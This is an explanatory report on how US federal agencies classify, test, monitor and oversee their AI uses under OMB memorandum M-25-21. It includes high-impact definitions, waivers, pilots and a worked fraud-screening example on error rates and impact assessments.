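# How US federal agencies evaluate AI systems before and after putting them into use

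## Who is responsible for checking a government AI system?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from office paperwork to decisions about people's health, money and liberty. The research institute Brookings analyzed agencies' published lists of AI uses in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). It counted 166 health and medical uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 170 law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses support benefits processing and other services.

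Evaluating a government AI system means checking that it is safe, works and is used lawfully, both before staff rely on it and while they do. Each federal agency evaluates its own AI and accepts the risk that remains; no single office does this for the whole government. Agencies must follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office. Those instructions apply to each use case, meaning an agency's use of AI for one purpose, rather than to the underlying model. If one bureau drafts newsletters with a language model and another summarizes patient records with the same model, the government has two use cases, and the second bureau will usually have to do far more testing.

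### Safe, effective and lawful

Suppose a border agency buys software that compares travelers' faces with a gallery of photographs. The software works well in trials, finding the right person 99 times in 100, and it poses little danger, because a wrong match only delays the traveler for a few minutes with an officer. But the agency took the photographs from another program, and no statute lets it reuse them, so the use is unlawful however accurate the software is. A hospital may have clear authority to use a tool that ranks emergency patients, and the tool may rank most of them well, but it is still dangerous if it misses the few who are about to deteriorate.

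Agencies need several kinds of evidence, usually from different people. Engineers can measure an error rate in a test, but whether an error injures somebody depends on what staff do with the output. Lawyers have to determine what the law allows the agency to do.

OMB's instructions for checking AI systems are in memorandum M-25-21 of April 3, 2025, signed by its director, Russell Vought. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines the risks of using AI to include those related to efficacy, safety, lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and appropriateness. The definition applies whether the AI makes a decision or only informs the person who makes it, and even when nobody notices that a decision took place, as when a program takes no action and does not report it. The causes Vought names include inaccurate output, discrimination,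 use of a tool for a job it does not suit, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders. The definition excludes the confidentiality of the data that goes into a model, which agencies handle in separate privacy and security reviews.

### From statute to agency policy

The authority for M-25-21 starts with the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and required agencies to publish plans for following it. In the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, Congress wrote into law the AI inventory, a list of current and planned uses that most agencies must publish. The inventory requirement began with an executive order two years earlier, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025), a report on generative AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

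Executive orders also bind agencies, but a later president can revoke them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September survey of federal requirements, traces the recent changes. President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set principles for trustworthy AI in government and created the inventory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added more than 100 requirements, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump called for OMB to revise its two AI memoranda from 2024. OMB responded in April with M-25-21, which replaced the 2024 memorandum on using AI, and a companion, M-25-22, on buying it. Despite the rescission, Brookings noted, OMB kept many of the structures of the Biden years, including the inventories and the Chief AI Officers, who oversee each agency's AI use.

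Agencies then write their own policies. M-25-21 gave each agency 180 days to publish either a plan for complying or a written finding that it neither uses nor expects to use AI covered by the memorandum. Agencies must do this again every two years until 2036. They also had 270 days to revise their internal rules on data, cybersecurity and privacy, and to draft a policy on generative AI. The Federal Reserve Board, on its *AI Use Case Inventory* page (2026), cites both the 2020 Act and M-25-21 as its reasons for publishing a list of its AI uses. Executive Order 13960 did not apply to independent regulatory agencies such as the Board, but M-25-21 covers the Board because OMB took its definition of "agency" from the statutes.

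Some of these duties are easier to undo than others. OMB cannot abolish the inventory, because Congress required it by statute. But OMB wrote the seven risk management duties for agencies' most consequential AI uses and can change them itself. It replaced the previous version after barely a year.

GAO found 94 government-wide AI requirements in effect as of July 2025, and ten executive branch groups with some role in overseeing or advising on AI. Neither figure measures how much testing agencies do. GAO drew the requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, some of which deal with semiconductor subsidies, data-center permits or AI exports.

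Two federal documents from the second half of 2026 bear on OMB's rule, M-25-21, but neither changes its text. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants likely falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. This is OPM's own interpretation of the rule, but it may well affect how agencies classify their hiring tools.

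The other document is Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Trump directed agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to future documents and leaves earlier ones unchanged unless they are separately amended. The order therefore did not change M-25-21, though newer agency papers may use the new terms for the systems it covers.

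The definition of AI could still change. *AI by any other name?* (2026), by the attorney Jennifer Dickey, notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out in late November, to propose legislation defining super intelligence. The order takes its current definition from a 2020 statute on AI research, whereas OMB's memorandum M-25-21 uses one from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. A new definition would therefore affect the testing rules only if Congress also changed the definition in the defense act or OMB rewrote M-25-21.

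### Who accepts the risk

No outside office in this chain has to approve an AI system before an agency starts using it. Under M-25-21, OMB receives compliance plans and yearly inventories, and it can demand records of how an agency manages its riskier uses. Agencies must also notify OMB within 30 days after they excuse a use from one of the required practices.

The White House has been just as wary of requiring AI developers to get prior approval. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, lets companies give the government early access to models with advanced hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the access is voluntary and that the order forbids interpreting it as a licensing or clearance requirement. An agency that buys a new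 model therefore cannot assume that another part of the government has cleared it.

M-25-21 divides the work inside an agency among three parties, one of which is the Chief AI Officer. This officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, roughly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The officer also maintains the inventory of AI uses, oversees compliance and arranges independent review of high-impact uses. An agency may give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

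The 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must also have an AI governance board, but smaller agencies do not need one. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs the board, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. Its members must include the offices responsible for cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights, among others.

OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, so the final decision may not be made by the officer or the board. It encourages agencies to choose people responsible for the results of the program that will use the AI. The official who accepts the risk signs the AI impact assessment, which describes a high-impact system's purpose, data, effects, costs and risks.

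The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" as a high-impact use. Under memorandum M-25-21, the department must test the tool and write the assessment itself. A reviewer from the department who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments before signing, but the memorandum does not require the official to act on them. The signature is separate from the authorization to operate, which is the formal decision that an information system's security risk is acceptable.

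One reasonable argument for this design is that people who run a clinic or a claims office know the harm a wrong answer can do there. Vought also wanted agencies to be able to act swiftly "with sufficient guardrails in place". The weakness is that nearly everyone who checks the system has a stake in it. The official who signs off wants the program to succeed, the reviewer works for the same agency, and the Chief AI Officer must both promote AI and police it. M-25-21 does keep one decision at a senior level by letting only the Chief AI Officer waive a required practice and barring the officer from delegating that power.

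### Checks from outside the agency

Several bodies can look at an agency's work from outside, mostly after the fact.

- OMB writes the rules, collects the inventories and can review whether agencies follow them.
- Congress passes the statutes, and its committees can question agencies about AI within their jurisdiction.
- GAO audits agencies for Congress and recommends changes.
- Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of agencies, report both to the agency's head and to Congress.
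- Courts can hear claims that an agency broke the law in using AI, but the claimant needs some other law to rely on, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public.

GAO has had a method for such audits since 2021, when it published a framework of questions for auditors about governance, data, performance and monitoring. Getting agencies to act on the findings is harder. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. GAO reported that by July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four. This suggests that an agency can leave GAO's advice undone for a year and a half, but it doesn't measure how well agencies test their systems, because the recommendations dealt with matters such as inventories and compliance plans.

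More recently, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (September 30, 2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general had called for an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification of high-impact uses. OMB had already ordered 24 agencies, including the Small Business Administration, to convene a board by early July 2025, well over a year earlier.

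### How much AI there is to check

OMB completed the newest government-wide inventory, which covers 2025, in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314. Government Executive reported that 56 agencies submitted inventories, while Brookings found 41 that documented any uses, presumably because the others had nothing to list.

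Estimates of growth vary more widely. Government Executive reported a 105% rise from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings calculated 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower estimate is more reliable because 1,757 was an early count, but even 69% overstates the spread of AI. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026), that the agency had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used, and now included research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses. GAO's narrower count, which covers 11 agencies, rose from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

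The total includes plans, pilots and retired uses as well as systems now in use. By Brookings' count, plans and pilots make up nearly 60% of the entries that give a stage of development. About 9% of all entries are uses that agencies have retired.

The inventory also omits many uses of AI. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not contribute to it, and other agencies may omit national security uses. Brookings cautions that it leaves out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Its coverage of ordinary commercial software is incomplete too. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to list every use of off-the-shelf products one by one, and lets agencies certify many of them together. Many federal workers have access to these products. FedScoop reported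 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 AI uses (about 12%) as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. OMB's testing requirements apply to high-impact uses, so how an agency labels a system largely determines how much checking it must get.

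## Which uses of AI must be evaluated, and which are exempt?

Agencies must follow the seven minimum risk management practices in memorandum M-25-21 only for high-impact AI. The memorandum encourages testing for all other AI but does not require it, though laws on privacy, security and discrimination still apply.

### The definition, word by word

Vought defined high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

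- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government marks as sensitive or classified

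"Principal basis" is the hardest part, and M-25-21 does not define it. The phrase is "a principal basis," so a decision can have more than one. If a disability examiner relies equally on a doctor's report and a software score, the score can count. Minor inputs do not. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, as long as the decision does not rest mainly on its output. A program that books rooms for asylum interviews is probably an example.

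Any one of the four kinds of effect is enough. M-25-21 doesn't define these terms either, but their ordinary meanings are often clear enough to apply. Revoking a license has a legal effect, an order that someone must obey has a binding one, and a cut in a monthly payment has a material one. "Significant" is the broadest term. If software misses a tumor on a scan, the patient's legal position doesn't change, but the effect on the patient's health is plainly significant.

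A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision. An agency can't remove a tool from this category just by having an employee approve each result, since the employee may approve nearly everything the tool proposes. Oversight can still be evidence of how much the employee relied on the tool.

### Fifteen groups of presumed high-impact uses

To spare agencies from starting with a blank page, OMB listed fifteen groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact.

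| Field | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transport | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control |
| Robots and vehicles | Physical movements that could seriously injure people |
| Attack and active defense | Measures that could seriously injure people |
| Hazardous substances | Transport, safety, design, development or use of dangerous chemicals and biological agents |
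| Engineering | Design, construction or testing of equipment and public works that would endanger people if they failed |
| Health care | Medical functions of devices, diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment, allocation of care under public insurance, and control of insurance costs |
| Government buildings | Control of access, and security |
| Trade and sanctions | Rulings and enforcement on sanctions, exports, investments and shipping |
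| Speech | Blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
| Law enforcement | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime, face and fingerprint matching, social media monitoring, tracking people, and decisions on bail, sentencing or parole |
| Immigration and travel | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry, asylum or permission to travel |
| Public spaces | Picking a person out of many by face or other biometric features |
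| Benefits and services | Applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
| Federal employment | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Legally binding responses, and conversations that directly inform an agency's decision |

The list isn't exhaustive, so agencies must also apply the definition to uses outside it. Its presumption is also circular, because OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, and an agency overcomes that presumption mainly by showing that the AI doesn't serve as one. An agency could therefore argue that the presumption never applied to its tool and that it needs no written finding. That would defeat much of the list's purpose. A safer reading is that any use in a listed field needs a documented decision on whether it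 is high-impact.

### Determinations and waivers

An agency can determine that a listed use does not meet the definition. "An appropriate agency official" puts the determination in writing and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who does not have to approve it but can overrule it at any time. The officer must give the determination to OMB on request, though a table at the end of M-25-21 lists determinations among the things agencies report to OMB directly. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, unless a law or government-wide policy prevents it. Once a determination is in place, none of the seven practices is mandatory for that use.

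An official who decides that a use outside the fifteen groups isn't high-impact doesn't have to file such paperwork. The public may see only the label in the AI inventory.

Waivers work differently, because the use stays high-impact and the agency is excused only from particular practices. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other relevant officials and after a written risk assessment of the specific system and its setting. There are two permitted grounds:

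- Following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall.
- Following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Suppose a hospital's old alarm software fails and the only replacement is an AI system that nobody there has tested. Weeks without an alarm might well be more dangerous than using the untested replacement, so the officer could waive the test and leave the other six practices in force. The second ground is looser because it depends largely on what the officer considers critical and unacceptable.

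The Chief AI Officer must recertify every waiver each year, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days after the officer grants or revokes a waiver. For the public, OMB required only a summary of each active waiver and its justification, to be posted by April 3, 2026. If an agency leaves the use out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

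Agencies can add their own requirements for waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Clara Langevin compared several agencies' plans in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists analysis. She found that waiver requests at the General Services Administration go to both the Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders, while a small criminal justice agency was still writing its procedure.

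### Pilots

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, an exemption that Langevin identifies as new in the 2025 memorandum. OMB attached four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
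- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

Some exemption for pilots is reasonable, because an agency often can't learn how a tool performs with real staff and real cases until it tries the tool on a few of them. But M-25-21 doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last, so a "limited" pilot at a large agency could affect thousands. The opt-out is also weakest where people have the least choice, such as at a border crossing or in detention.

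Outsiders can learn little about what happens in a pilot. OMB requires agencies to list pilots in the inventory, but agencies have to answer its questions about testing, impact assessment and independent review only for fully deployed high-impact uses. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the Chief AI Officer's certification either.

### What the memorandum leaves out altogether

M-25-21 does not cover basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular AI application for agency use. A government laboratory can use AI to study how proteins fold without following the memorandum, but the exemption doesn't cover developing its own benefits software. OMB exempts less research from the inventory. Agencies must list a research use if the AI currently controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into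 operations.

It is unclear whether common commercial products are exempt from the testing rules. Vought's memorandum borrows a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes a common commercial product with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". But the memorandum defines high-impact AI as a kind of "AI", not a kind of "AI system", so the exclusion does not clearly apply to the testing rules. OMB's inventory instructions also suggest that an ordinary product can have a high-impact use. Agencies may normally report everyday uses, such as drafting documents, in bulk, but they must list any high-impact use separately.

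The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has a narrower version of the exclusion. To be excluded, a product must be widely available and have "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities", the law firm Covington explains in *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). A spreadsheet with an AI feature would qualify, but a product sold purely as a chatbot probably would not.

M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If programmers code a formula that cuts off a benefit when income passes a threshold, the minimum practices would not apply, even though an error could harm thousands of people. A simple system can still count as AI if it learned from data, as a small statistical model does when it learns its weights from past cases.

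M-25-21 also excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. It neither names an official who must decide whether each of these exclusions applies nor requires a public written finding.

### Three invented examples

A benefits office might use a chatbot to draft letters. A caseworker decides a claim, asks the chatbot for a letter stating the result, and corrects the draft. The chatbot's output is not a basis for the decision, so the use is probably not high-impact, and the office can report it along with other drafting tools. The classification changes if the caseworker first asks the chatbot whether to deny the claim. It may also change if the chatbot translates a legally binding letter into Spanish, because such translation is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

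A model that ranks job applicants is much easier to classify. It is high-impact because hiring is on the presumed list and access to employment is one of the six interests. A manager's signature on the final choice doesn't change that. If 400 people apply for a federal job and the manager reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores, the other 380 people lose their chance because of the score, however carefully the manager judges those 20.

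The third tool flags benefit claims for review. Fraud detection is on the presumed list. If a flag stops payment until an examiner is free, the output is the basis for an action with a material effect, even if the examiner later clears the claim. If the agency pays every claim on time and the examiner decides from the file without seeing the score, the agency has a plausible case for a determination that overcomes the presumption. It would still need to check whether the tool sends one group of claimants to investigators far more often than others.

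A similar disagreement arose at the Small Business Administration in September 2026. FedScoop reported that the agency's inspector general had examined a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory. The inspector general considered the use high-impact. Managers, who had read the same definition, said it was not, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

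### The personnel office's memo on hiring

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), advised agencies that four uses are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, position descriptions and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for example by screening résumés and summarizing candidates
- checking a hiring file for missing documents or errors before a final offer
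- analyzing completed hiring as a whole, such as how long it takes

Kupor's reasoning depends on what justifies the decision. In OPM's view, if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision and the AI output generally isn't a principal basis for it. Kupor accepts that human oversight does not exempt a use "by itself". If an official approves AI summaries without checking the underlying applications, the use remains high-impact.

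OPM applies the same reasoning to scores and rankings, but with stricter conditions. An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirm that the plan yields that score. If the AI is the only scorer and nobody can review how it reached the result, its output is likely a principal basis for the decision, even when an official certifies it. The hypothetical manager who never opens 380 applications would fail these conditions too.

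Kupor wrote the memo in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Agencies must still assess their own workflow and document any finding that a use is not high-impact. They must also follow other hiring laws, which include requirements to apply veterans' preference correctly and accommodate disabled applicants. An appendix has model wording for a determination, with blanks for the facts of the workflow.

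In the post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explains why the office stepped in. He writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI used in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. A personnel officer who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency get the benefits. In Starr's example, AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, and the official still compares the whole application with the job requirements.

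That example is persuasive if the official reads the whole application. But agencies use the tool largely to save time, and an official with 400 applications will be tempted to read the summaries closely and skim the rest. OPM's conditions also require that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, which is hard to know without a test. An agency could test this by having some officials decide with the summary and others without it, then comparing the outcomes. Under OPM's interpretation, the rule that makes a full set of checks mandatory doesn't apply to the agency, though OPM does ask for sampling and quality checks in résumé screening.

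Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. He worried most about AI tools used to evaluate applicants. He argued that a tool that summarizes applicants and makes recommendations about them will probably strongly influence the decision, whether or not the agency calls it a principal basis.

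### How wide should the category be?

The main argument for a narrow category is that scrutiny should match risk. A reviewer who must assess a meeting scheduler has less time for a tool that reads cancer scans. Another argument is that fewer reviews let agencies adopt AI faster. In its 2025 fact sheet on the memorandum, the White House contrasted a "pro-innovation" approach with the previous administration's "risk-averse" one, and promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in the White House's announcement (2025).

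A single category may also help agencies. The 2024 memorandum had separate labels for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one expert who expected a single determination to be "significantly easier" for agencies.

These are good reasons to leave out the letter-drafting chatbot, but they are weaker for a tool that influences who gets a job or a benefit. Labeling a use high-impact does not prohibit it, as both Kupor and Anex-Ries point out. The agency has to devote time and staff to testing and review, which seems reasonable for decisions of that kind.

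The main objection to a narrow category is that agencies classify their own uses, and an office that wants a tool quickly has an incentive to find that the tool isn't a principal basis for any decision. Agencies also differ in who decides whether a use is high-impact. At the EEOC, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, an AI governance board decides, whereas M-25-21 allows any "appropriate" official to do so. Langevin warns that such differences will depend more on agencies' resources than on the risks of their work.

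The share of AI uses labeled high-impact varies widely between agencies. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, the Department of Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to 59%. Across the government, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact and then determined were not. These figures don't prove that any agency misapplied the definition, since agencies do different work and a use presumed high-impact can fall outside it.

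The published reasons rarely show whether a use should be exempt. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that outsiders could not double-check them. Checking them would require seeing how staff use the output, but M-25-21 requires agencies to publish only a summary.

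## What must an agency do before and after a high-impact system goes into use?

An agency that labels a use high-impact must apply the seven minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, unless it has a waiver or the use is still a pilot. Two of them come before staff start relying on the system:

1. pre-deployment testing
2. an AI impact assessment

The other five apply while the system is in use, though the agency has to prepare for most of them beforehand:

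3. monitoring of performance and harm
4. training for the people who operate the system
5. human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. human review and appeals for people affected
7. feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document that they had put these practices in place for both new systems and those already in use.

### A tool that screens a million claims

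Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 benefit claims a year and buys a tool to screen them for fraud. One percent of the claims are fraudulent. The tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. The agency suspends payment on each flagged claim until an examiner reviews it, so the use is high-impact.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
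| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The tool classifies 949,500 claims correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But only 9,000 of its 58,500 flags are correct, or about 15%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. A program that never flagged a claim would be right about all 990,000 honest claims and score 99%. Accuracy also gives equal weight to missing a fraud, which costs the government money, and wrongly suspending a payment, which may leave a family unable to pay its rent.

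The tool may still be useful. If examiners picked claims at random, only 1% of their reviews would find fraud, so the tool makes each review about 15 times as likely to find it. Whether that justifies suspending 49,500 payments depends on how long the suspensions last and how well the agency already catches fraud.

### Testing before use

Vought requires agencies to "develop pre-deployment testing" and prepare plans to reduce risks. Both must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and agencies must identify the benefits they expect.

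For the fraud tool, this mainly means testing on a realistic mix of claims. Suppose the vendor tested it on 10,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. With the same error rates, the tool would have raised 4,750 flags, of which 4,500 (95%) were right. On the agency's own claims, only 15% of flags would be right, even though the tool's error rates hadn't changed.

The test must also include enough frauds to measure the detection rate precisely. A random sample of 1,000 claims contains about ten frauds. If the tool catches nine of them, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000 frauds, the interval narrows to roughly 88% to 92%. The agency would need about 100,000 random claims to find that many frauds. It could instead add known frauds to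 a smaller sample, then correct for the added cases when it estimates what share of flagged claims would be fraudulent in practice.

A harder problem is knowing which claims in the test are actually fraudulent. If the agency relies on the findings of old investigations, it measures how closely the tool agrees with past investigators, who will have missed some frauds and may have looked harder at some groups of claimants than at others.

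M-25-21 also directs agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. That saves money, but a test on unemployment claims may reveal little about how the same tool would handle farm loans, where fraud and honest mistakes look different.

Often the agency can't inspect the tool at all, because the code, the model and the training data belong to the vendor. It must then use another method, and the memorandum gives two examples:

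- The agency sends queries to the system and observes the outputs.
- The agency gives the vendor evaluation data and gets the results back.

The agency could run several thousand old claims with known outcomes through the fraud tool. It could then resubmit some with a single detail changed, such as the ZIP code, and see whether the flags change. This could show that the tool's flags depend on where people live, though it would not explain how the model works inside.

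An agency has less control over a test if it gives the test claims to the vendor, which could train its model on them and score higher without improving the tool. In his procurement advice, Vought encourages agencies to check for this where practicable. An agency can also protect itself by withholding the correct answers and keeping some claims for a second test.

### The seven parts of the impact assessment

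The agency must complete the AI impact assessment before it deploys the system. The table lists the seven elements that Vought requires, with invented entries for the fraud tool.

| Element | What the agency must document | Example for the fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process | Money saved by catching 9,000 frauds, compared with what examiners catch now |
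| Data and model capability | The data behind the system, how people collected and prepared it, whether it is fit for the purpose, any information on legally protected groups, and whether the agency will release it | Which years of claims the vendor used, and who decided which were fraudulent |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects of using or not using AI, and planned remedies | How long 49,500 honest claimants would wait for their money |
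| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures to follow after significant modifications | A new test each year and whenever the benefit rules change |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | The license fee and the examiners' time |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | A warning that the assessment relies on the 95% accuracy figure |
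| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk | The head of the claims program signs |

The cost entry can change whether a tool is worth using. If an examiner needs half an hour for each flag, 58,500 flags take 29,250 hours, or a year's work for about 14 full-time employees, about 12 of whom would be clearing honest people.

The seven elements don't include test results. An agency would sensibly report them under "model capability", but the supporting material the memorandum specifies there is a summary of the data. An agency could therefore arguably complete every element without reporting any error rates. A good reviewer would call that a gap, but the official who accepts the risk could still sign.

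M-25-21 also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This is sensible if two regional offices use the fraud tool in the same way, but less so if one uses its flags only to decide which claims to read first and the other uses them to suspend payments.

### While the system is in use

Monitoring must include testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to identify harm to the system's performance or security and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. It must also be designed to detect changes in the system, the data and the setting. For example, if fraud fell from 1% of claims to 0.5%, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent would drop from 15% to 8%, even if the software stayed the same.

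Examiners look only at the claims the fraud tool flags, so without further checks the agency will have good records of wrong flags but almost none of the 1,000 frauds the tool misses. To estimate how many frauds it misses, the agency has to investigate a random sample of the claims the tool didn't flag. Only about one in 940 of those is fraudulent, so the sample must include many thousands of claims.

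Operators must receive periodic training that is specific to the system and to how they use it. The most useful fact to teach examiners here is that about 85% of flags are wrong, because an examiner who doesn't know this may treat a flag as evidence of guilt. After clearing 20 honest claims in a row, an examiner may also start clearing everything by habit. Agencies must also assess and oversee operators, so the agency could add known fraudulent claims to the queue and count how many the examiners catch.

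M-25-21 also requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". It doesn't require a person to approve every output. According to a footnote, an automatic safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm. Where practicable and consistent with its existing practices, the agency must also have a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. For the fraud tool, a fail-safe might release a suspended payment if no examiner has opened the claim within ten days. It might also stop all automatic suspensions if the number of flags suddenly doubles.

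When "appropriate", an agency must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. It can extend an appeals process it already has. But if that process begins only when the agency formally denies a claim, a person whose payment has been suspended cannot appeal yet. To adapt the process for the fraud tool, the agency would have to let people challenge the suspension itself.

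Finally, the agency must give end users and the public a way to provide feedback where appropriate, and must use that feedback in its decisions about the AI. Vought recommends methods such as usability tests, published requests for comments, customer surveys and public meetings. Here the end users are the examiners, who will probably be the first to notice if the tool keeps flagging seasonal workers because their income is irregular.

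### When an agency must reassess or stop

Every impact assessment must include a procedure for reassessing the system after a significant modification. Vought defines a significant modification as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which people use it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Retraining the fraud model on new claims could qualify. A change in how the agency uses the same software could also qualify, such as extending the tool to housing aid or suspending payments based on flags that previously determined only the order of review. A new screen layout probably wouldn't qualify unless it changed how examiners read the scores.

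The agency decides whether a change is significant. The memorandum doesn't set a deadline for the reassessment or require the agency to pause the system in the meantime.

M-25-21 has three rules on stopping:

- If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function.
- If the AI isn't performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the agency has taken steps to comply.
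- If proper risk mitigation is impossible, the agency must cease using the AI.

The first rule is the easiest to apply because it is easy to tell when an impact assessment or training program is missing. The second depends on what the agency considers an appropriate level. The word "safely" also matters, because an agency that switches off its fraud tool overnight still has many claims to check and may have reassigned the people who used to check them.

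### What the memorandum leaves open

An agency can satisfy M-25-21 with very different amounts of evidence. The memo sets no minimum test size and no pass mark, so the official could accept the fraud tool whether 15% of its flags are right or only 5%. The agency's own staff can run the test, and the agency doesn't have to publish the results or the impact assessment.

Several duties also have qualifiers. Testing and human review during use are required "where feasible", a fail-safe "when practicable", appeals "when appropriate" and feedback "where appropriate". Agencies must develop processes for tracing how they evaluated the system, but only "where possible". The agency makes the first judgment about what each qualifier requires.

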